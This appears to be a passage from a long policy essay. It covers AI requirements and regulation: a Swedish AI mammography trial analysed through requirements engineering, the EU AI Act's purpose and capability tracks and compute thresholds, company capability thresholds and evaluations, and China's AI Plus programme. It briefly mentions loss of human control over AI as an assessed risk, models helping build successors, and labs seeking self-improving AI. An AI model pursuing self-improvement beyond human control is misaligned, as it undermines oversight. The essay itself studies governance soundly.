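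The rules fit the history of AI and weapons research fairly well. Most of the weapons in Project Hindsight improved on existing ones, while DARPA's self-driving vehicle of the 1980s had no reliable vision software to improve. The program for couriers with hearing loss used speech recognition that already worked, and it removed the whole obstacle. A lesson-planning program leaves most of the work to the teacher. It may still be worth having, but a funder should expect less from it and should not assume it has solved a school's problems because it meets its specification.

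On this view, Weyl and colleagues are right that many needs are institutional, but some of their remedies are more technical than the needs they address. A tamper-proof label showing that a camera took a photograph, for example, cannot make someone trust the newspaper that printed it.

### Would general models get there first?

The simplest objection to all these proposals is that more capable general models will soon meet the same needs, so narrower work is a waste of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that they cannot rule out AGI but think it is distant. They add that people could use its supposed arrival to argue against almost any long-term investment. They want society to prepare for several futures, including some without AGI.

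Their reply depends on how quickly a particular tool pays for itself, not on AGI being distant. If a tool for teachers costs $20 million and brings $8 million of benefits a year, it covers its cost after two and a half years, even if a general model makes it worthless the next day. The claim that AGI is distant has become harder to defend. Weyl and colleagues note that in June 2026 Anthropic's research division released data on models that had begun to help build their successors.

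Making a model capable also does not ensure that people will put it to use. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Humanist Review* essay, gives Acemoglu's example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got little from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. That is a bold forecast to base on the history of slower technologies, since general models can increasingly write the software that connects them to other systems.

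A deeper problem for the pro-worker argument is that it weakens as models become more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues say AI will usually be better at helping experts than at replacing them, because an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful despite making mistakes. But once the mechanic's Assistant is right often enough, the airline can give its advice to someone with less training, and the same software becomes the Automator.

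Tools that help people do their current jobs can pay off before that happens. Training is riskier because, for example, a mechanic who spends two years learning to maintain spacecraft will need many more years of well-paid work to make the training worthwhile.

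## Breast screening and the EU AI Act: where safety requirements come from

An airline that replaces trained mechanics with software and novices has to know that its aircraft will still be safe. The company that wrote the software can't determine this alone, because safety also depends on the age of the fleet and on whether a tired novice follows the software's suggestions. Engineers have an exact rule for this kind of dependence, and it explains why safety requirements are much easier to write for some AI systems than for others.

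### A requirement needs a setting

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the rule in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the *machine* that engineers will build from its *environment*, the part of the world that matters to the project. Requirements describe the environment as the customer wants it to be, and *domain knowledge* describes it as it is, whatever the machine does. The rule is:

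K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification of the machine and K is the domain knowledge. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S. The facts in K must be true, and K and S must not contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. S can mention only what the machine can sense or control. "Find the women who have cancer" is therefore not a specification for screening software, because the software receives images and has no direct contact with patients.

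Suppose a hospital wants to find 60 percent of the breast cancers in its area. 70 percent of women come for screening, and radiologists act on 80 percent of the software's correct flags and find no cancers that the software misses. If the software flags 90 percent of the cancers in screened women, the hospital finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 percent. Perfect software would raise that only to 56 percent, so no specification for the software can meet the requirement. The hospital has to change the facts in K, for example by persuading more women to come. If 85 percent came, it would find 61 percent of the cancers with the same software.

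If a statement in K is false, the machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes an electronic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to move off. The software cannot sense what the driver wants, so the designers might have it release the brake when the engine speeds up, assuming that only the accelerator pedal can cause this. If the air conditioning can also speed up the engine, the brake may release on a parked car.

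A general-purpose model comes with no K, because nobody has specified who will use it, for what, or what they will do with its answers. These facts can greatly change the result. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the same descriptions, the language models alone named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some users left out important details and others misread the answers, which only a test with ordinary users could have revealed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

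### What the Swedish trial had to show

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram, which takes up a lot of scarce specialist time. The need was to free some of that time without missing more cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-scoring images.

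The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. This is close to what the women care about, since each woman with an interval cancer had gone home from screening believing she was fine.

A trial cannot prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the researchers set a margin in advance. They would accept the new method only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than under standard screening. With a standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, that allows up to about 35 extra cases per 100,000. The margin cannot be worked out by studying the software, because someone has to judge on the patients' behalf how much risk is acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time.

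| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its requirement. By a simple calculation, about two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 20 percent.

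The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive and is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 for the AI group. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to 78 percent even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. The next screening would probably have caught many of the extra tumours, and those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some may have been harmless, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. A developer who tuned software for sensitivity alone could score very well by finding harmless tumours.

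The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and fewer aggressive tumours, and interim results had shown that radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Gommers and colleagues concluded that the method "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice" (quoted in The ASCO Post).

Their conclusion depends on the facts in K. The trial used one company's software in one part of Sweden, with radiologists who were used to reading in pairs. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save, and the trial does not show whether the same software would help there. The last women joined in 2022, but the main result appeared only in January 2026, when the software was more than three years old. Each new version is a new S, so a hospital has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

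### Rules that follow the intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases most of its requirements on a system's intended purpose, but a smaller part, which applies to general-purpose models, bases them on capability.

On the purpose track, the Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Providers can sell *high-risk* systems only after meeting a set of duties. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as most medical software does, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The software in the Swedish trial falls into this class. Most other systems face only light duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

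The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. A maker of mammography software should expect some clinics to drop the second reader even for the highest scores, and some radiologists to accept a low score without looking properly. The provider must choose metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The system's data must reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it.

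These duties closely match the rule from requirements engineering, because the intended purpose supplies the setting. The provider must write down part of K and check that the system is safe given those facts. But the Act requires only that the system do no unacceptable harm. A hiring program that was accurate enough and fair could comply even if it saved nobody any time. Someone who starts from a need would also require the system to help.

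The purpose track also needs people to write the details for each kind of use, which has taken longer than lawmakers expected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, saying the main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU rushed the delay through so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that deadline.

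| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

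Mammography software must already satisfy EU law on medical devices, so the delay does not leave it unregulated. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes how the amendments rely more on this kind of law. The Commission can now limit the AI Act where a sector's own rules contain similar requirements, and the Act no longer directly covers machinery. Hiring and credit software often has no equivalent rules, and job applicants will wait until the end of 2027 for most of the Act's protections.

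### The chatbot that gives medical advice

A woman who finds a lump in her breast might ask a chatbot about it before she sees a doctor. If the chatbot tells her it is probably nothing and she waits six months, the harm could be as great as if a radiologist had missed the tumour. But the purpose track would probably not cover the chatbot.

The provider states an AI system's intended purpose, so if a company sells its chatbot as a general assistant and says it is not for diagnosis, EU law will normally not treat it as a medical device. The AI Act's list of high-risk purposes includes prioritising emergency patients but not giving general health advice. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't cover such a chatbot. A company that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms therefore has a reason not to call it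 a medical product.

The Act handles some changes of purpose better. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to prioritise emergency patients takes on the duties of a provider. But the woman at home is using the chatbot privately, and the Act rightly places no duties on her. This means nobody has a duty under the Act to make the chatbot safe for her question.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the main changes in the 2026 amendments. The office now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator can look at both the model and the chatbot. This does not make the chatbot any more likely to count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss note that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These could narrow the gap if they give weight to how people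 actually use a product.

A law could close more of the gap by treating widespread use as a purpose, regardless of the provider's terms of service. Once millions of people use a chatbot for medical advice, regulators can describe that setting, and the Oxford trial shows that researchers can test a system in it. But a popular general model has hundreds of common uses. If each one needed a study like Sweden's, testing would never keep up with new models, so a regulator would have to choose the few uses where bad answers do the most damage.

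### Rules that follow capability

The Act's other track starts from the model, because providers of general-purpose models cannot list everything people will do with them. All providers must document their models, pass information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

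The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each managing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The provider must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on factors such as test results or number of users.

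Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this, and companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define risk levels in advance and say which level they would not accept.

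Lawmakers chose computing power as a trigger for practical reasons. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and an outsider can estimate it from the size of a data centre. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and even then finding out takes months. More computing has also generally produced more capable models.

### Why compute is a weak proxy

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He adds that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, and he attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According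 to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the company's largest models may still have used more.

These figures matter most where the legal threshold is higher than Europe's. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so most of the 2026 Claude models appear to fall outside that definition. Anthropic may still have duties under the law because of larger models. But a rule meant for the most advanced systems works poorly if it misses systems that advanced the frontier. Pho (2026) reported other gaps in the law in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law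 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The same uncertainty affected a debate in Washington. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that this was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers, potentially giving richer laboratories an edge. In the figures Kaplan published four days later, the gap is less than a factor of ten for most of Anthropic's recent models. Sacks still has a point about cost, because a small company can use 10²⁵ operations on a mediocre model and face the same duties as a leading laboratory.

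A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in about 15 months. Catch-up progress, or how fast later developers can match what others have already done, may be faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about advanced AI, gives a central forecast of about twentyfold for the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. At twentyfold, the same ability would reach the EU threshold in about nine months.

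Whether this is a problem depends on the hazard. The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, so an older ability can drop out of the stricter group as those models improve. That is reasonable for an ability that matters mainly because few people have it, such as persuading voters more effectively than a rival campaign can. It makes much less sense for help with making a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous when a cheap model provides it.

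A regulator could use a better proxy than compute. Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for pacing frontier AI development. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it is measured before the second stage, in which developers teach the model to solve problems and write code, so a laboratory could make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan lists three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Compute and loss are best used to help regulators decide which models to test, and neither can replace the tests.

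### What only a capability test finds

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and they aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

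A list of intended purposes would not have led anyone to this, because the models had no users and no stated purpose. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The companies looked because they wanted to know what their models could do before release, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

The finding also shows why purpose and capability call for separate requirements. Suppose a bank requires that only the account holder can move money out of an account. Its specification is that the software checks a digital signature. The bank's engineers also assume, as part of K, that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key because the mathematics is too hard. If the bank uses one of the affected methods, a model in an outside laboratory has made that assumption unsafe, even though the bank's software still meets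 its specification.

A purpose-based requirement concerns whether a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. A capability test measures what people could do with a model that they could not do before. The result matters to everyone whose safety depends on that thing being difficult, including people who never use AI. Passing one kind of test is no evidence about the other. For example, the Swedish software would be harmless in the hands of a spy, and a model that can break codes might be useless at reading mammograms.

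Starting from needs therefore greatly improves the safety requirements an organisation can state in advance, such as what a hospital needs from screening software and how much risk it will accept. It does little for requirements that guard against unknown threats. A bank in 2025 could not have asked for protection from a mathematical method that nobody knew about, but it could have listed the facts it was relying on, which would help a laboratory decide what to test.

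### Capability thresholds in company policies

Several AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. If tests suggest a model may have such an ability, the company must add protections before going further.

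To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate some of the main steps in an attack. One group has access to the model and the other does not, and the difference in how often they succeed is the model's contribution. Such a test borrows from the purpose track in having a stated user, a task and a comparison group, much like the Swedish trial, although the company hopes never to serve this user. The most useful capability thresholds are probably those that describe a setting in this way. For example, "help a novice make a weapon" is much easier to test than "be very good at biology".

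Thresholds like these have the advantage of applying before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and they track the hazard much more closely than compute does. A company that commits to them early also decides before it has a finished model ready to earn money.

But a capability threshold is of little use if tests can't show whether a model has crossed it, and tests can become less informative as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests for the ability to do AI research, so those tests could no longer rule out a higher level of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic had made the right decision but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer for the next major model.

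Outsiders also struggle to check a company's answer. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it had far more access than outsiders usually get. But other experts cannot examine the reasoning, whereas doctors who doubt the Swedish trial can redo the calculations from its published numbers. The company also sets its own thresholds and can change them, and its competitors are free to set theirs higher.

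Two further difficulties would remain even with better tests. Companies can set thresholds only for dangers they have thought of, and they will miss some important abilities. The danger from an ability also depends on the state of the world. A model that can break today's encryption is a serious threat while banks and governments still depend on that encryption. Once they have switched to the new standards, the same model will threaten mainly old messages that somebody has copied and kept. A sensible threshold for cryptography would therefore be stricter in 2026 than in 2036, and whoever sets it will have to know how far along the banks are in switching.

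## China's AI Plus programme

China's AI Plus programme asks nearly every part of the economy to adopt AI and sets targets for how widely people should use it. The programme tries to influence what people do with AI, whereas the EU AI Act sets conditions for systems that companies have already decided to build. AI Plus is the largest national policy to put use ahead of frontier capability, so it is a good test of whether a state can change the race for general AI by concentrating on uses.

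### What the State Council asked for

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the programme in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It named six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It listed uses for AI in each field. Some address obvious problems, such as doing jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, helping with medical diagnosis, and warning of disasters. Others seem to start from the technology rather than from a need, such as combining AI with the metaverse and developing AI companions.

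The document's only two numerical targets are that more than 70 percent of the relevant users should have "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables with AI built in, so a person who replaces an old phone may well count towards the target regardless of how they use the new one.

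The State Council's main instruments are pilot bases, government funding, long-term investment, public procurement and common technical standards. A *pilot base* is a shared site where firms can test AI on real industrial tasks before paying to install it everywhere. The State Council also told officials to be more tolerant of failed trials. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the work. Unlike the donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine, the State Council did not promise to buy a particular product at a set price.

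The State Council's document asks for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs, but sets no numerical targets for any of them. The Chinese academic Gong Ke told a Davos audience that it doesn't mention AGI because the government puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. Despite the request for chip breakthroughs, he also said that the document doesn't mention chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

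AI Plus is now part of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan as favouring broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. A commentary in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, had expected a lot of hype and a big bet on robots and similar systems.

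### Targets that count users

Ministries and cities have added their own targets. In the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies aim to get three to five general-purpose models into deep use in manufacturing. The ministry's October 2026 plan for the software industry, described in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), sets targets for 2028. Chongqing's municipal government promised in its *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025) to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year before the national deadline. Its *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划* (2026) covers the years to 2030.

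| Plan | Numerical targets | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| National programme | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Use of smart devices and agents |
| Manufacturing | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 benchmark firms | Use, and model firms |
| Software | AI development platforms in over 20,000 large firms, 100 flagship agents by 2028 | Use, and products |
| Chongqing | Over 70% in 2026, 80% in 2027 and 90% in 2030; core AI industry above 250 billion yuan (about $37 billion) by 2030 | Use, and the size of the industry |

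None of these targets measures whether a problem has been solved. Suppose two provinces each have 100 coal mines and 40 deaths a year. The first installs AI in 90 mines, mostly for paperwork, and deaths fall to 38. The second installs it only in the 20 most dangerous mines, where machines take over the riskiest jobs, and deaths fall to 25. Only the first province meets the 90 percent target, but the second prevents 13 more deaths a year.

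Counting users is defensible at an early stage, because people often find uses for a general-purpose technology only once they have it. Adoption is also easier to count than deaths prevented, which depend on many things besides software. But officials who compete to raise adoption rates have a reason to choose whatever is quickest to install. Renewable energy quotas had a similar weakness, because they mostly favoured the cheapest technology.

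The energy plan comes closer to starting from needs, because an engineer can define success for each proposed use before choosing any software. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy, these uses include predicting equipment failures, matching renewable power supply to demand, and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining and offshore drilling work.

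Officials name most of the needs. The State Council chose the fields, ministries write the sector plans and cities adapt them. Firms have some influence over the details. In Jinan, the industrial software company Inspur Yunzhou is building a pilot base for software that designs products and controls factories. It plans 20 demonstration projects and wants to address complaints that such software is hard to upgrade, awkward to use and poorly matched to real production.

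The State Council's document describes citizens as consumers, pupils, patients and workers to be retrained. It gives them no procedure for proposing or rejecting uses of AI, and directs officials to build public support through "propaganda and guidance". It therefore leaves open whose objectives AI should serve, a question Acemoglu has raised about AI in general.

The State Council asked for training and for more innovation in areas that create many jobs, but it set no employment target. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says about 320 million people work in China's gig economy without workers' rights or social welfare provision, and warns that job losses from AI could be a blind spot for Beijing. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that the programme could bring both huge growth and more social unrest.

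AI Plus is mostly a capabilities-first policy in what it funds, because it starts with AI and leaves each sector to find a use for it. It relies on demand pull to spread the results, with the state paying for trials and acting as a buyer. This can bring AI into many workplaces without anyone asking whether something else would solve the problem better.

### What officials have measured

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the NDRC puts the overall "penetration rate" of AI in key industries at more than 80 percent. China has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases. A month earlier, the commission had counted more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that widely use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

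The 80 percent figure does not show that China has met its 2027 target early, because the target covers devices and agents, while the reported figure covers AI of any kind in selected industries. Xinhua also does not define penetration, so a factory with one camera checking for scratches might count as much as one that runs entirely on AI.

There is much less evidence of benefit. Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who presented the figures, said AI was showing "enormous potential" to improve efficiency, reduce risks and save money, but neither news report gives a number for output, costs or accidents. The government could measure the benefits fairly cheaply. It is already introducing AI sector by sector, so it could compare accident rates or output in similar firms that got help earlier and later, much as economists compared Indian villages with and without a monsoon forecast.

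Some Chinese experts are cautious too. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, expects quick progress in mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics, where the problems are clear and firms can measure the value. He wants slower expansion in education, health care and government, where he warns against putting concepts before results.

Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told China Daily that the main obstacles to using AI widely in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large AI models. If he is right, a factory would gain more from better data and cheaper installation than from a more capable model. This is the best argument for putting use first, and it holds even if the adoption targets are badly chosen.

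### What the laboratories are trying to build

The government's emphasis on use has not stopped Chinese companies from competing at the frontier. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points to three recent models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking in summer 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also did well on coding tests. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States is narrowing.

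The fullest account of what such a laboratory wants comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who met investors in May 2026. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) summarises the record of that meeting. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told Li and Wen's newspaper that the record was genuine. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it.

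Liang said DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI. He called chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, the advance of 2025, and agents the advance of 2026. He expected models that keep learning after training to come next, then models that can develop their own successors, and only then robots that do housework or care for the elderly. He described DeepSeek's consumer and business products as by-products of this work. The company does not make video generators because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence.

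Liang's order of priorities is almost the reverse of the government's. Through AI Plus, the government is calling for assistants in medicine, finance and many other fields. Liang told investors that the most sensible course in China was to put everything into general agents, starting with coding, and to leave agents for doctors and finance until later. He expected a general system to make the specialised ones easier to build.

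Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, with Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, among the exceptions. But by November other laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not systems far beyond it.

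### Too few chips

Chinese laboratories still train their models with much less computing power than American ones. The simplest explanation is that they can't get enough chips, rather than that they are choosing restraint.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which implied that the computers in four buildings could use at most 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. By their estimate, the three buildings already running hold about 113,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

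Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, if the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

Comparing single buildings doesn't show how much computing power each country has, since China could spread its chips over more sites, but total chip production also suggests that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. American export controls restrict Huawei's access to the best manufacturing and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly. Epoch AI, which published both estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic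 supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that by September 2026, Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips was so high that the company had shelved plans to sell them abroad.

Liang's account is direct evidence that chips limited DeepSeek. He said he chose each model's size by working out the largest one his resources could train, and that only computing power stopped him from going further. He estimated that the largest models abroad used about 800 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, against tens of billions in China. Kimi K3, released two months later, uses about 104 billion. The gap has therefore shrunk if his foreign figure was right, but American companies rarely publish such figures.

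Part of the chip shortage results from Beijing's own policy. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. It was willing to slow Chinese laboratories for a while to become less dependent on foreign suppliers. The limits restrain frontier training, but their purpose is to strengthen China in the long-term AI competition.

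How China divides its chips also matters. ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a quarter of Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger alone. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were training their own large models and wasting resources. AI Plus could worsen the shortage, since chips running factory agents aren't available to train new models. If the programme slows frontier training at all, this is probably how, though the effect would be unintended.

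### The American mix

The United States also names problems for AI to solve. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort, led by the Department of Energy, to use AI in science. The order required the department to list at least 20 challenges of national importance in fields such as fusion energy, critical materials and biotechnology. Such a list is closer to starting from needs than an adoption rate is, because physicists can tell whether someone has solved a fusion problem.

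But the order also describes America as being in a race for global dominance in AI, and the White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Much more money goes to the race than to the list. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the premise in Washington is a decisive contest, in which the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. He thinks this picture is incomplete and could lead to results far worse than the threat.

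### A different race, or the same one by other means

Many analysts think China is competing to put AI to use more than to build the best model. Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical products such as cars and robots, partly because of chip shortages and partly because of policy. American Affairs magazine warns Americans not to dismiss this focus on adoption as settling for second best, since it may be a sincere bet on how countries will benefit from AI. On this view, the United States could build the best model and still gain less from AI than a country whose factories, hospitals and farms use it well.

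Others see adoption as part of the race to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that some Chinese work seeks AGI, rather than near-term economic benefits, through machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Factory robots would then be a way to gather experience as well as make goods.

Liang told investors that business revenue at DeepSeek's level of technology would eventually depend on customer demand rather than on how many chips the company had. He also thought a few hundred million dollars of business sales could bring the company close to profit. A government that persuades thousands of firms to use AI therefore creates customers who could pay for his AGI research.

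Brookings treats efficiency as a separate contest, but Liang said lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models with the same chips. The same efficiency gain can make AI cheaper for a small manufacturer and bring a laboratory closer to the frontier.

Both readings can be true, because the first fits the officials who write adoption targets and the second fits the laboratories much better. The analysts who see a different race would have a stronger case if a Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips chose not to train a bigger model. There is no sign of that yet, and Liang said he would go to great lengths to push the limit.

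### The warning in *Qiushi*

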